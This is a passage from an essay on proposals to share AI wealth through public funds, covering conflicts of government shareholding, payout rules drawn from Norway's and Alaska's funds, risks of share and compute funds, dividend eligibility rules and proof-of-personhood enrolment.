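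Huddleston and DeHaven describe how government shareholding in AI companies might go wrong. A regulator might hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of the public's shares. A procurement office might favour a company the government partly owns over newer rivals. A president could press companies to serve political aims and call it looking after the public's investment. They cite a dispute in which the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to change its product for the Pentagon. The government owned no shares at the time, so the case also shows that officials can put pressure on a company without them, though shares would give them another way to do it.

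The Treasury already gains when AI companies do well, because it taxes their profits, and defenders of public ownership could point this out in reply. But a profits tax gives the government no reason to prefer one company to another. If customers leave OpenAI for a startup, the Treasury taxes the startup instead, while a fund that holds OpenAI's shares loses money.

Oil states have faced a similar conflict. Prospect points out that Norway is committed to developing its petroleum industry and still licenses drilling in the Arctic, despite its climate ambitions. But Norway's fund invests only abroad, so the pressure to keep drilling comes more from owning the oil than from owning the fund.

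Prospect questions whether Altman's offer to donate a 5 percent stake is a bribe, suggesting that it would be a bargain for him if it bought protection from regulation or a ban on Chinese competitors. Nobody has shown that OpenAI asked for anything in return. But Huddleston and DeHaven are right that a company that needs federal contracts and permits cannot make such a gift on ordinary market terms, and the pressure could come from the company or the government. Tech Policy Press made a related criticism of OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund, that it would tie social programmes to the industry's success.

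The worry grows if Hammond was right that people defend a fund that sends them cheques. Americans would hardly notice $6 a year from OpenAI, but $1,000 a year from the whole industry would give many of them a reason to oppose any safety rule that might lower the payment.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the public needs a say in how a few companies remake work and public debate, and that ownership can provide one. European governments hold stakes in large manufacturers such as Volkswagen and Renault, and have sometimes used them to keep jobs at home. Public stakes can also be profitable. The American government's holding in Intel was worth five times its cost by July 2026, though one stake's gain is weak evidence of how others will perform.

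Owning half of a company may not give a public fund much control over it. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share held by its founders will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust will choose most of the directors. A public fund with half of the other voting shares would have about a quarter of the votes on those matters, unless the law overrode the special share.

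The conflict is easier to manage if the government gives up control of the fund. According to the Hoover Institution, Canada's public pension fund invests more than C$700 billion under a board that politicians do not run, and changing its rules takes broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. Such a board could collect AI profits without pressuring regulators, but it could not also block a dangerous product when the public objects, a power Sanders wants his commission to have. No design gives the public both full control and full neutrality, so a fund has to choose how much of each to have.

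Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders share the senator's aims but want governments to build and run their own AI models (*Bernie Sanders' AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good*, Berkman Klein Center, 2026). This would give the public control over at least one model without taking anyone's shares. It would not pay a dividend, and the government would be regulating its own competitors.

### Who has a moral claim?

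The moral case for sharing oil is that nobody made it, so no individual has a better claim to it than anybody else. The company that pumps it has earned a return on its work and equipment, but not the value of the oil underground. AI has no equivalent of the oil underground, because people made all of it.

Sanders argues that far more people helped create AI than the companies have paid. His office describes the foundation of AI as "the collective knowledge of humanity and the creative work of tens of millions". Schneier and Raghavan add that the companies could not build good models without this material, and that replacing it would be very expensive. They support equal payments because nobody can trace which words shaped which answer, and because paying by the word would encourage people to produce rubbish.

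Opponents can accept all this and still reject the size of the levy. Supplying one input justifies a claim to only part of the value, because chips, engineering and investors' money also went into the product. People also learn from books and public websites without owing the authors a share of their later income. The best reply is that AI companies copy this material in bulk and sell products that compete with the people who wrote it. That supports some payment but does not justify 50 percent or any other figure.

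The claim also extends beyond the United States. Several readers of the 2023 essay complained that their writing had trained the models too, but they would get nothing. Schneier and Raghavan had suggested that other countries could charge their own fees on AI used within their borders, but a poor country whose people wrote a lot and buy little AI would collect almost nothing. Oil has the same difficulty, since if nature belongs to everyone, it is hard to see why only Alaskans should share Alaska's oil, especially as the federal Treasury paid for Alaska in 1867.

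A government can also justify taxing AI without settling who created it. Wossnig notes that in rich countries, tax takes about a third of what it costs to employ someone. When software replaces a worker, the value becomes profit, which governments tax more lightly, so they must make up the lost revenue. This is a strong reason to tax AI profits, but it doesn't give anyone a right to an equal payment. A government could just as fairly spend the money on hospitals or on the people who lost their jobs.

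## How much can a fund pay each year without running down?

A government that collects AI shares or AI taxes has to decide how much to pay out each year and how much to keep. Oil states have faced this decision for half a century, because they can sell each barrel only once. Economists therefore call oil a wasting asset. They usually advise turning it into other assets, such as shares and bonds, and spending only what those assets earn after inflation.

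Suppose an oil field brings a government $100 million a year for 20 years, and the government can earn 4 percent a year above inflation on its savings. If it spends everything, residents get $100 million a year for 20 years and then nothing. If it spends $54 million a year and saves $46 million, the savings reach about $1.36 billion by the time the field is empty. Four percent of that is about $54 million, so the government can keep spending the same amount forever.

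A fund keeps its value as long as it pays out no more than its real return, which is its return minus inflation. If a fund earns 4 percent after inflation and pays out 5 percent of its value at the start of each year, it shrinks by 1 percent a year. After 69 years, both the fund and its yearly payment are half their original size (0.99^69 ≈ 0.5). Few of the people who voted for the extra 1 percent would live to see this, which is one reason politicians find it easy to overspend.

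### Three payout rules

The oldest rule is to spend only the cash that investments bring in, such as interest, rent and company dividends. It made sense for Alaska in 1980, when the Permanent Fund held only bonds and interest rates were high, according to Rietveld's *A Rules-Based Permanent-Endowment Model for Alaska*, which the fund's trustees commissioned. Interest rates then fell for decades, and large funds moved into shares, which earn much of their return by rising in price. By 2000, cash income was typically less than the 4 to 6 percent that such funds wanted to spend.

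Minnesota had a rule like this for its school fund until this year. According to *What Constitutional Amendment?* (Indivisible Twin Cities, 2026), published by a campaign group that wanted the rule changed, the fund holds around $2.3 billion and has grown by close to 8 percent a year over the past decade, but the state constitution let schools receive only the interest and dividends, or about 2.5 percent of its value. In November 2026 voters approved larger payments. *Minnesota voters approve school funding boost without raising taxes* (Dernbach, 2026) reports that schools in Minneapolis and St. Paul will each get about $1 million more a year.

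Another rule is to pay a fixed percentage of the fund's market value. Rietveld traces it to economists writing in 1974, including Litvack, Malkiel and Quandt, who argued that "It is the size of the total return, not its composition that matters". Managers can then pick investments without worrying about which ones pay cash. The rule also cannot empty a fund, because the payment shrinks as the fund does. But the payment rises and falls with share prices, which is awkward for a government with salaries to pay or a household that relies on a cheque.

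A fund can smooth its payments by paying a percentage of its average value over several years. If its value has been rising, the average lags behind and the fund pays less than the stated percentage of its current value. If its value has just dropped, the fund pays more than that percentage, at a bad time to sell assets.

### Norway's 3 percent

Norway puts the state's net income from oil and gas into its fund and aims to spend only the fund's expected real return. It estimated that return at 4 percent when it adopted the rule in 2001, and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017, after years of falling interest rates had made 4 percent look too optimistic. The percentage is a long-run target, so the government may spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. Since 2017 it has usually withdrawn somewhat less than 3 percent, but it withdrew more in 2020, during the pandemic.

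Norway's method is stricter than spending a constant amount from the start. In the oil field example, a government that followed it would save the whole $100 million each year and spend only 4 percent of what it had saved so far. It would spend nothing in the first year and $80 million a year by the time the field was empty. Later generations would do better than the first, which is easier to accept in a country that was already rich.

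Three percent of the Norwegian fund's roughly $2 trillion is $60 billion, or nearly $11,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. All of it goes into the national budget, so Norwegians get public services and lower taxes instead of a dividend. The 3 percent rule is a guideline, not a constitutional requirement, and governments follow it because most parties in parliament support it.

### Alaska's 5 percent

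Alaska's legislature chose a higher rate, with a yearly draw of 5 percent of the fund's average value at the end of the first five of the last six financial years. For the year that began in July 2026, the five values were $81.5 billion, $75.9 billion, $77.6 billion, $80.0 billion and $84.7 billion, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). They average $79.9 billion, so the draw was $4.0 billion. Because the formula leaves out the most recent year, legislators know the sum well before they write the budget.

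The fund was worth $91.9 billion at the start of that year, so the draw was about 4.3 percent of its value. By Rietveld's figures, the effective rate was between 3.8 and 4.5 percent in each of the rule's first five years. Alaska has paid out less than 5 percent only because the fund has been growing.

Whether the fund can afford this depends on the period. Over the 42 years to December 2025 it returned 8.8 percent a year, about 6 points above inflation. Over the last five of those years it beat inflation by only about 3.5 points. Deven Mitchell, the corporation's chief executive, told the Alaska Senate Finance Committee (2025) that the data suggested 5 percent was a difficult target. The Legislative Finance Division's *Overview of the Governor's FY27 Budget* (2026) reports a forecast return of 7.3 percent and inflation of 2.5 percent, leaving 4.8 percent after inflation. At that return, with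 an effective draw of about 4.5 percent, the fund would roughly hold its value, with little to spare.

A bill in 2026 would have lowered the rate in steps from 5 percent to 4.5 percent by 2033. This would have cost the state $85 million in the first year and about $485 million a year once the rate reached 4.5 percent, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Fiscal Note* (2026). The fund's consultant, Callan, testified that the lower rate would produce larger yearly payments after about 12 years, because more money would have stayed invested. That seems optimistic, because the fund would have to become 11 percent larger than it would have been at the 5 percent rate for the payments to match, and at an extra half a point of growth a year this takes about 22 years. The bill cleared the Senate's finance committee on 1 April, and the bill tracker LegiPlex lists no later action in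 *Permanent Fund Pomv Available For Approp* (2026).

### How an $80 billion fund could run short

The draw has to come out of the earnings reserve, which is a small part of the fund. Rietveld measures the risk of a shortfall with a coverage ratio, the reserve's balance divided by the next year's payments. The ratio fell from 16.7 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2023. The reserve shrank from $12.8 billion to $10.5 billion, but the ratio fell mostly because payments rose from about $770 million, when the reserve paid only dividends, to $3.6 billion once it also supported the state budget. The ratio had been nearly as low in 2013, at 3.2, but a shortfall then would have hurt only the dividend.

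Inflation-proofing also takes a lot of money out of the reserve, since a dollar saved in 1980 now buys about a fifth of what it did then. Legislators generally made the yearly transfers under a formula in state law until oil prices collapsed. They then transferred nothing in the financial years 2016, 2017, 2018, 2021 and 2022, but made up for it with very large transfers. Together with the regular transfers, these took almost $13 billion out of the reserve between 2020 and 2023, just as the state was beginning to rely on it.

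After two more years without transfers, the state committed $1.7 billion to inflation-proofing for the year that began in July 2026, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Committed to Alaskans* (2026). The trustees say that over the past decade legislators moved $11.3 billion of the $15.9 billion the formula required, a shortfall of $4.6 billion. But the legislature counts a separate $4 billion transfer from 2022 as inflation-proofing paid in advance, which cuts the shortfall to about $573 million, according to Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year, but the money is spoken* (2026).

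Moving money between the accounts changes only how much legislators can spend, not what the fund is worth, because the corporation invests both as a single portfolio. Skipping a transfer makes it more likely that the reserve can cover the next draw, but it also leaves more of the savings where a simple majority can spend them.

KTOO's *Permanent Fund leaders again call to restructure fund as spendable cash dwindles* reports that in early 2025 the legislature's chief budget analyst, Alexei Painter, calculated a 46 percent chance that the reserve would be too small for a full draw at least once in the next ten years. Mitchell repeated the figure to legislators. This would be much less drastic than the fund running out, since the principal would remain, but the state budget would have a shortfall because it relies on the draw for most of its general-purpose revenue.

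The estimate is unstable. Modelling for the trustees a year earlier had put the chance of an empty reserve within ten years at 20 percent, according to Institutional Investor's *The Board of Alaska Permanent Wants Reforms*. By January 2026 Painter's office had lowered its figure from 46 to 33 percent, mainly because the fund had realised $5.9 billion in a year, against a forecast of $4.6 billion. If the state stopped inflation-proofing whenever the reserve ran low, the chance fell to 24 percent. Realised earnings rose to $8.2 billion the next year, so the risk today is probably lower again. But the underlying problem remains, because the corporation expects to realise about 6.2 percent a year, which is less than a 5 percent draw plus 2.5 percent inflation.

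Managers could also create spendable money when they needed it by selling shares that had risen and buying them straight back. The gains would then count as realised earnings and go into the reserve. On 30 June 2026 the fund had $17.9 billion of gains on investments it had not yet sold, according to Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). Rietveld discusses a policy of this kind as a fallback. A government that wanted to raid the fund could do the same. In the 2025 hearing, Senator Jesse Kiehl asked Mitchell whether a new governor could realise the gains on the whole portfolio and use $17 billion for anything, and Mitchell said yes. The principal that Alaskans think of as untouchable covers only deposits and past transfers, which leaves out most of the growth.

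### One account or two

The trustees have wanted to merge the two accounts since 2000. The constitution would then cap the yearly draw at 5 percent of the fund's average value. Painter said this would eliminate the risk of a missed draw. *The Impact of Constitutionalizing the POMV and Capping the Draw*, a summary of the proposal, says the constitution would protect 95 percent of the fund, compared with about 73 percent now. Nobody would need to vote on inflation-proofing, since everything above the draw would stay invested.

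Brad Keithley, who campaigns against dividend cuts, thinks merging the fund's accounts would protect state spending at the expense of the savings. In *The Friday column* he calculates that the fund's real return reached 5 percent in only 29 of 48 years, and in only four of the last ten. In the other years, a 5 percent draw from a merged account would have come partly out of money that the constitution now protects.

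Whether a fund can keep up its payments depends on its average return, not its number of bad years, because it can pay 5 percent in a bad year if it earns 10 percent in a good one. Over 42 years, the average return was high enough. Keithley's worry is stronger when applied to the future. If the real return settled at 4 percent, the reserve would eventually run out under the present system, and legislators would have to stop paying 5 percent. With a merged account, nothing would stop them, and they could keep paying 5 percent while the fund lost half its value over 69 years.

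One compromise would cap the draw at 5 percent or the fund's average earnings over recent years, whichever was lower. Bruce Tangeman, an Alaskan columnist, suggested a three-year average. Keithley prefers five years, because the shorter average varies too much, and would count only earnings above inflation. The cap would protect the fund when returns are low, but it would also cut the draw after several bad years, when the state might need the money most.

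Keithley also disputes that the reserve is in danger. In *Brad Keithley's Chart of the Week* he points out that only the draw has to be in cash. The state could inflation-proof the principal by assigning it investments that have already gone up in price, and the estimated risk falls below 20 percent if cash has to cover only the draw. He is right about the accounting, since both accounts share one portfolio. But a crash can wipe out unrealised gains, and the principal would then lose its protection against inflation just when the fund was weakest.

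Neither version of the trustees' amendment passed the legislature that ended in 2026, but it is likely to return. According to Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins intends to push for an amendment. Keithley now says he could accept a single account if the same amendment also gave residents half of every draw and tied state spending to the size of Alaska's private economy. The earliest voters could decide is the next general election, in November 2028.

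### A fund made of chips

A government could hold AI wealth as data centres and pay people in either computing time or rental income. Chips wear out and become outdated much faster than inflation erodes savings. If a $100 billion cluster of AI computers lasts five years, the owner has to put aside about $20 billion a year to replace it before paying anyone. That figure is $25 billion if the computers last four years and about $17 billion if they last six.

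If the cluster earns $30 billion a year after electricity and staff, the government can pay out $10 billion a year, or about $29 for each American, without running it down. It could also pay out the whole $30 billion, or $88 each, for five years, and then the cluster would be worthless. The cash coming in would be the same under both policies until the computers began to fail.

Alaska's legislators skipped inflation-proofing in the 2026 financial year, which left the fund's principal about $1.5 billion, or 2.5 percent, short. A government that supplied AI compute would face the same temptation to skip replacing chips in any year when money was tight, and skipping one year would reduce its computing capacity by about a fifth.

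Falling chip prices reduce the cost of replacing the cluster, but they also reduce its rental income. If chips of the same power cost half as much in five years, the government could replace the cluster's capacity for $50 billion, but customers would also pay much less to rent it. To keep its share of the world's computing, the government would have to spend more than it set aside, because everyone else would be building too. Altman's plan to distribute eight in every twenty tokens avoids this problem because the companies would still own the computers and would have to replace them out of their other sales.

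### A fund made of AI shares

Shares do not wear out in the same way, since a company normally replaces its equipment before it reports a profit, but getting cash out of them is difficult. The table shows what different holdings would pay each of 340 million Americans every year at three payout rates. The valuations are the ones used in the proposals or expected by investors in 2026.

| Holding | Value | 3 percent | 4 percent | 5 percent |
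|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every large AI company | $7 trillion | $618 | $824 | $1,029 |
| 5 percent of every large AI company | $700 billion | $62 | $82 | $103 |
| 5 percent of Anthropic, at $1.9 trillion | $95 billion | $8 | $11 | $14 |
| 5 percent of OpenAI, at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $4 | $5 | $6 |

The Sanders bill assumes the top right-hand figure, $350 billion a year, all of which would come from company dividends because the fund could not sell its shares. Companies pay the same dividend on every ordinary share, and private shareholders would own the other half, so the total payout would have to be $700 billion. That is more than two and a half times Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, annualized. Without share sales, the fund would in practice follow the same kind of rule that Minnesota has just abandoned, with far lower dividends.

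If Congress allowed sales, the fund could sell 5 percent of its holding each year. After ten years it would own about 30 percent of the companies instead of 50, with proportionally fewer votes. The payments could still keep their value if share prices rose by 5 percent a year after inflation. But the public would gradually trade control of the companies for cash, and control is the part of the bill that Sanders values most.

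Share prices may not rise so steadily. If the companies lost value, a fund that owned half of each would bear half of the loss, and the payments would fall. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says that the companies "would bear the losses, not the federal government", but this is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

Suppose the price of every share in the $7 trillion fund halved, and the shares then earned 5 percent a year after inflation. Each year the fund pays out 5 percent of either its current value or its average value over five years, selling shares if necessary.

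| Year after the fall | Paid on current value | Paid on five-year average | Part of the fund paid out, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1,029 | $1,029 | 5.0 percent |
| 1 | $515 | $926 | 9.0 percent |
| 2 | $515 | $819 | 8.3 percent |
| 3 | $515 | $709 | 7.4 percent |
| 4 | $515 | $596 | 6.4 percent |
| 5 | $515 | $483 | 5.2 percent |

With averaging, each person gets about $990 more over the first four years and has time to adjust. But the fund has to sell many more shares at the low price, and it ends up 11 percent smaller. From the fifth year on, people receive less than they would without averaging, and the payment settles at around $460. If prices recovered quickly, averaging would look much better, because it would have spared people a sharp, unnecessary cut.

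A fall of this size is quite possible in a single industry. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 78 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Alaska's fund aims to keep only about a third of its money in listed shares, with the rest in bonds, property, private companies and other assets, partly to avoid losing this much when one market falls. Its chief investment officer, Marcus Frampton, blames the fund's recent lag behind its benchmark mainly on owning relatively few expensive technology stocks. An AI fund would start with its money concentrated in one industry, and a ban on sales would keep it concentrated.

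Large swings in returns also lower the amount a fund can safely pay, even when the average return is good. Shares that rise 60 percent in one year and fall 40 percent in the next have an average return of 10 percent a year, but $100 invested in them becomes $160 and then $96. A fund that paid out 5 percent a year on the strength of that average would run down. Holding shares in private companies such as OpenAI adds a further problem, because the fund would have to base its payout on valuations from their last funding rounds, which may be well out of date.

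The standard remedy is to sell some of the AI shares and buy a broad mix of other assets. Selling them would weaken the insurance against job losses that Korinek and Lockwood see in AI shares, which is a reasonable argument for keeping much of the fund in them. But that argument doesn't justify a 5 percent payout, which is high even for Alaska's diversified fund. At Norway's 3 percent, the $7 trillion fund would pay about $618 a person each year, if it could raise the cash.

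## Who should receive a share?

Dividing a payout by 340 million assumes that everyone in the United States gets a share. Actual schemes leave people out, whether on purpose or by accident. Alaska has unusually inclusive rules, yet in 2024 it paid 624,489 dividends, enough for about 84 percent of its 741,147 residents.

### Alaska's rules

To receive Alaska's dividend, people must have lived in the state for a full calendar year and must apply by 31 March. They must still live there when they apply and intend to stay indefinitely. Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 43.23.005. Eligibility* (2024) also restricts the dividend to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum.

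Because the rule counts whole calendar years, arriving a day or two later can delay a first dividend by a year. Someone who moved to Alaska on 31 December 2024 could collect one after 21 months, but someone who arrived two days later has to wait 33 months, until October 2027. A resident who decides to leave after applying in January still gets that October's payment.

Alaska residents may spend up to 180 days a year outside the state for any reason and still qualify for the dividend. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Absence Guidelines* allow longer absences only for listed reasons, including full-time study, military service, medical treatment, caring for a dying relative and training for the Olympics. Even then, the person must return for 72 consecutive hours at least once in the two years before the dividend year, and prove it with boarding passes or similar records.

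The division presumes that a person who has lived mostly outside Alaska for five years has moved away. To rebut this, the person must show at least 30 days in Alaska over those five years and continuing ties such as a home or voter registration. In a recent case before the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings, the division had counted 28 days but left out the applicant's travel in 2023. Legislators keep getting requests to change the list of allowable absences, and a 2026 bill concerns pilots (LegiPlex, *Pfd Eligibility; Pilot Allowable Absence*, 2026).

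Children qualify from birth if a parent does, without having to meet the one-year residence requirement. A parent or guardian applies for them and receives the money, and a child cannot later sue the state over how the parent spent it, according to FindLaw. Young people whose parents never applied can claim the missed years themselves between the ages of 18 and 20, though only 27 did so in 2019.

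People lose the dividend for any year in which an Alaska court sentences them for a felony or they are in prison for one. Repeat offenders also lose it if they are jailed for a misdemeanour. The state spends some of the dividend money on prisoners' health care. In 2019 it spent $17.8 million, enough for about 11,000 more dividends that year. Since September 2026, people whose convictions a court has overturned can ask the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division to review the years they missed, according to its *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

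Alaska's deadline for dividend applications is strict. In *In the Matter of K.L*, a case before the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings, a prisoner put his application in the jail's mailbox on Sunday 30 March 2025. The post office stamped it on 1 April, a day late, and he lost the $1,000. The judge upheld the denial because the law makes no exception for prisoners, and noted that rural Alaskans also have to plan ahead. The post office in the village of Rampart opens for four hours on three days a week. In a case from the year before, also before the Office of Administrative Hearings, an applicant reached the post office too late on a Saturday, and it was closed on Sunday, the day of the deadline. Both applicants would have been paid if the state had accepted applications a day late.

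### Denials, fraud and running costs

The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) details the work of administering a payment that is supposed to be simple.

| In 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| Valid applications for that year's dividend | 667,484 |
| Applications marked for closer review | 224,859 |
| Denied after review | 23,177 |
| Decisions on informal appeals | 4,003 |
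| Denials overturned on informal appeal | 2,616 |
| Decisions at formal hearings | 135 |
| Fraud tips received | 513 |
| Fraud convictions | 15 |

Staff checked a third of all applications by hand and approved 80 percent of those. People who appealed informally, for a fee of $25, won nearly two-thirds of the time. Many of them sent in paperwork they had failed to provide earlier, so the reversals were not all due to careless work by the division. It is more worrying that there was only about one appeal for every six denials, because some of the people who didn't appeal would probably have won.

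Tips from the public were a poor way to find fraud. Investigators cleared 459 cases in 2019 and found fraud in 73. Checking government records against each other caught far more ineligible people. When the division compared its list with changes of address reported to the post office, it picked out 885 applications and denied 627, though not all of those applicants were dishonest.

Identity theft is rarer but harder to spot. A Pennsylvania man used the stolen identities of seven Alaskans to apply for their 2022 dividends, according to KMXT's *Charges* (2025). The seven payments would have been worth about $23,000. He pleaded guilty and went to prison, according to Alaska Native News' *Pennsylvania man pleads guilty, receives prison time for 2022 PFD fraud scheme*.

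The division asked for $9.6 million for the financial year 2026, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *FY2026 Governor’s Budget Overview* (2025). That is about $15 for each person paid, or 1.5 percent of a $1,000 dividend. The cost per person barely depends on the size of the payment, so it matters more for the smaller AI proposals. A 3 percent levy on AI revenue would have raised about $9 for each American in 2026, so at Alaska's costs the government would have spent more on checking applications than it paid out. A national scheme could be cheaper per person, but the government would have to send such a small payment automatically or as part of another benefit.

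### Zobel v. Williams

Alaska originally planned to pay long-time residents more than newcomers. Its 1980 law was to give each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state, so someone who had lived there since statehood would have received $1,050. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued, and the court froze the payments while it considered the case.

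In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that an Alaska law paying larger dividends to longer-term residents was unconstitutional. Alaska argued that the law would encourage people to stay, encourage careful management of the fund, and reward residents for past contributions. The court replied that paying people for the years before 1980, when the law was passed, could not influence what they did afterwards. It also held that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate purpose, because a state could then set university fees, taxes or access to public jobs by length of residence.

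Alaska's argument about careful management was stronger than the ruling suggests. If a fund must divide its income equally among a growing population, current residents have a reason to demand large payments before newcomers arrive. Shares that grew with years of residence would have weakened this incentive. The justices did not deny this, and they left open whether a state could count only years of residence after its law took effect. Alaska instead switched to equal payments, included children, and sent the first cheques that year.

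The ruling prevents states from paying residents a larger AI dividend for having lived there longer. It would also be hard for a state to argue that longer-standing residents deserve more because more of their writing trained the models. A state can still require a reasonable period of residence to show that people really live there. But in 1999 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that gave new arrivals lower welfare payments for their first year, so states can't use a waiting period simply to save money on newcomers.

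Federal courts hold Congress to a similar principle of equal treatment among citizens, but give it much more freedom over immigrants. In 1976 the Supreme Court let Congress require older immigrants to live in the country for five years before enrolling in part of Medicare, the public health insurance for the old. A federal AI dividend could therefore exclude recent immigrants, but it probably could not pay citizens according to how long they had lived in the country.

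### Do dividends attract or keep residents?

Alaska's 1980 dividend law listed reducing population turnover among its aims, but the evidence that the dividend did this is weak. Between 1982 and 1984, the state's population grew by 13 percent even though the payment fell from $1,000 to $331. Between 1985 and 1988, the payment doubled, but the population fell by almost 9,000 after the price of oil collapsed. People evidently moved for jobs. Since the early 2010s, more people have left Alaska for other states each year than have arrived from them, although it is the only state that pays a dividend like this.

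The dividend may still have had an effect, since more people might have left Alaska without it. But $1,000 a year after a wait of up to 33 months is a poor reason to move there. A larger payment could matter more, and so could a compute allotment if AI companies or workers found it useful to be based where they could claim one. A whole country can limit this effect through immigration law, which American states cannot do.

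### People who miss out, and automatic enrolment

In 2000 Alaska received 619,063 applications for its Permanent Fund dividend, about 8,500 fewer than its population. In 2024 it received 666,213, and the gap was 75,000. Many of the people who didn't apply were ineligible, especially recent arrivals and prisoners, while some applicants were students or soldiers living elsewhere. But there were recent arrivals and prisoners in 2000 too, so some eligible people have probably stopped applying. The dividend lost half its value after inflation between those years, which may have made applying seem less worthwhile. When applications fell in an earlier year, officials guessed that talk of the fund being in trouble had discouraged people from applying, according to the Juneau Empire's *Fewer Alaskans sign up online for Permanent Fund dividend*.

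Countries with a population register can pay people without asking them to apply. From 2022 to 2024, Austria returned carbon tax revenue to the public through a yearly *Klimabonus*, paid to everyone who had lived there for at least 183 days of the year. The government found recipients in the residence register and paid into the bank accounts it had on file, or sent vouchers by post. The bonus reached people who would never have filled in a form, including many whom voters had not expected to receive it. In 2022 the general secretary of the governing People's Party resigned in protest at payments to asylum seekers. A new government abolished the bonus in 2025.

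The United States has no such register. In 2020 the tax authority sent pandemic payments automatically to people who had filed tax returns or received Social Security, but then had to write to about 9 million others who might be owed money. Most of them had incomes too low to require a return, and a dividend would help this group most. Alaska is better placed because it already uses the dividend application to register voters unless they opt out. It could also renew the dividend automatically for anyone whose other state records showed no change, since two-thirds of applications need no special review. However, it would then pay more people who had left the state without reporting it.

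### Tribal rolls and children's money

More than a hundred Native American tribes share casino profits among their members. Eligibility depends on enrolment, which each tribe defines for itself. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina requires descent from someone on a 1924 tribal roll and at least one-sixteenth Cherokee ancestry. Members can collect wherever they live, which avoids Alaska's trouble with absences.

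When a tribe divides a fixed sum equally, its members have a financial incentive to remove others. If they remove a tenth of the membership, everyone left gets 11 percent more. In 2004 and 2006, the Pechanga Band in California removed around 200 adults, who lost casino payments reportedly worth over $100,000 a year each. The tribe said that their ancestors did not meet its membership rules, while those removed said the motive was money. Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that federal courts should mostly leave membership to the tribes.

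National citizenship is a safer basis for eligibility because the Supreme Court held in 1967 that Congress cannot take it away from someone who does not give it up. Noncitizen residents have no such protection, and in 1996 Congress cut many legal immigrants off food stamps through ordinary legislation. If an AI dividend included them at first, a later Congress could remove them, which would raise everyone else's share.

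Tribes also handle children's payments differently from Alaska, which pays the parents. The federal gaming law of 1988 requires tribes to protect the interests of minors, and many hold the payments in trust. The Eastern Band used to release the whole sum at 18 to members who had finished high school, but later spread it over several years because families worried about a single large payment at that age. A child who received $1,000 a year in a trust earning 4 percent above inflation would have about $25,600 at 18. Under Alaska's rule, the parents would have received $18,000 over those years and could have spent it on the child's food and clothes.

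Whether to pay a child's share to the parents now or hold it in trust depends on the size of the payment. If it is small, poor families probably gain more from having the money now, but a dividend of $20,000 a year for each child would give some parents control of a lot of money meant for their children. Compute is harder to hold in trust than money because chips become outdated, so the trustee would have to sell each child's allotment every year and keep the cash.

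### Citizens, residents or everyone alive

The AI proposals differ on eligibility, often without discussing it. Altman's 2021 plan covered adult citizens, and his 2025 plan covered the whole world. OpenAI's paper refers to citizens, and the $1,000 figure for the Sanders bill is based on everyone living in the country. Dividing the same $350 billion a year among these groups would produce very different payments.

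| Who gets a share | People | Each | Family of two adults and two children, all citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the United States | 340 million | $1,029 | $4,118 |
| US citizens | 315 million | $1,111 | $4,444 |
| Adults in the United States | 265 million | $1,321 | $2,642 |
| Adult US citizens | 240 million | $1,458 | $2,917 |
| Everyone alive | 8 billion | $44 | $175 |

Excluding children changes a family's income far more than excluding immigrants does. A single parent with two children would get $3,088 if everyone had a share, and less than half that if only adult citizens had one. Alaska's choice to include children looks right for cash dividends, because children cost money to raise and poor households have more of them. The case for including them is weaker for compute. Young children have no use for a trillion tokens, so their allotments would in practice be extra compute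 for their parents.

The argument for covering the whole world rests on need as well as on who wrote the training text. Forty-four dollars would make little difference in Ohio, but in Burundi, where output per person is around $200 a year, it would be worth more than two months' income. But only national governments can tax AI companies, and they answer to voters who would each give up about $985 a year. Oil states have never shared their dividends with foreigners on equal terms, and I see no reason to expect AI-rich countries to behave differently.

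A global compute allotment could in theory avoid this, since a company could distribute it without going through a government. But OpenAI does not offer its services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, where about a fifth of the world's people live. More than 2 billion people are offline, and roughly 800 million have no official proof of identity.

### One account for each living person

A company giving away compute needs to know that each account belongs to a living person who has no other account. Otherwise someone could open a thousand accounts and sell the compute. Stealing seven Alaskans' identities took some effort, but AI agents can now fill in thousands of forms. Proof of personhood means showing that an account holder is a real person who has not signed up before, ideally without revealing who they are.

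World, which Altman co-founded and which launched in 2023 as Worldcoin, is the largest attempt to enroll each person only once. A metal sphere called an Orb photographs both of a person's irises. Software turns the pictures into a string of numbers and compares it with those of everyone already enrolled. If nothing matches, the person gets a digital credential on their phone and, in many countries, some of the project's cryptocurrency. They can later prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without showing which one. By late 2025 World had enrolled more than 15 million people.

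Comparing everybody with everybody else gets harder as the numbers grow. If the system mistakes one stranger for another once in every trillion comparisons, the expected number of people wrongly turned away is:

False matches = error rate × N² ÷ 2

If a check for duplicate enrollment wrongly matched one in every trillion pairs of people, it would produce about 58,000 false matches among the 340 million people in the United States. Among 8 billion people it would produce 32 million, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population. Each false match would leave someone needing another way to prove that they had not already enrolled.

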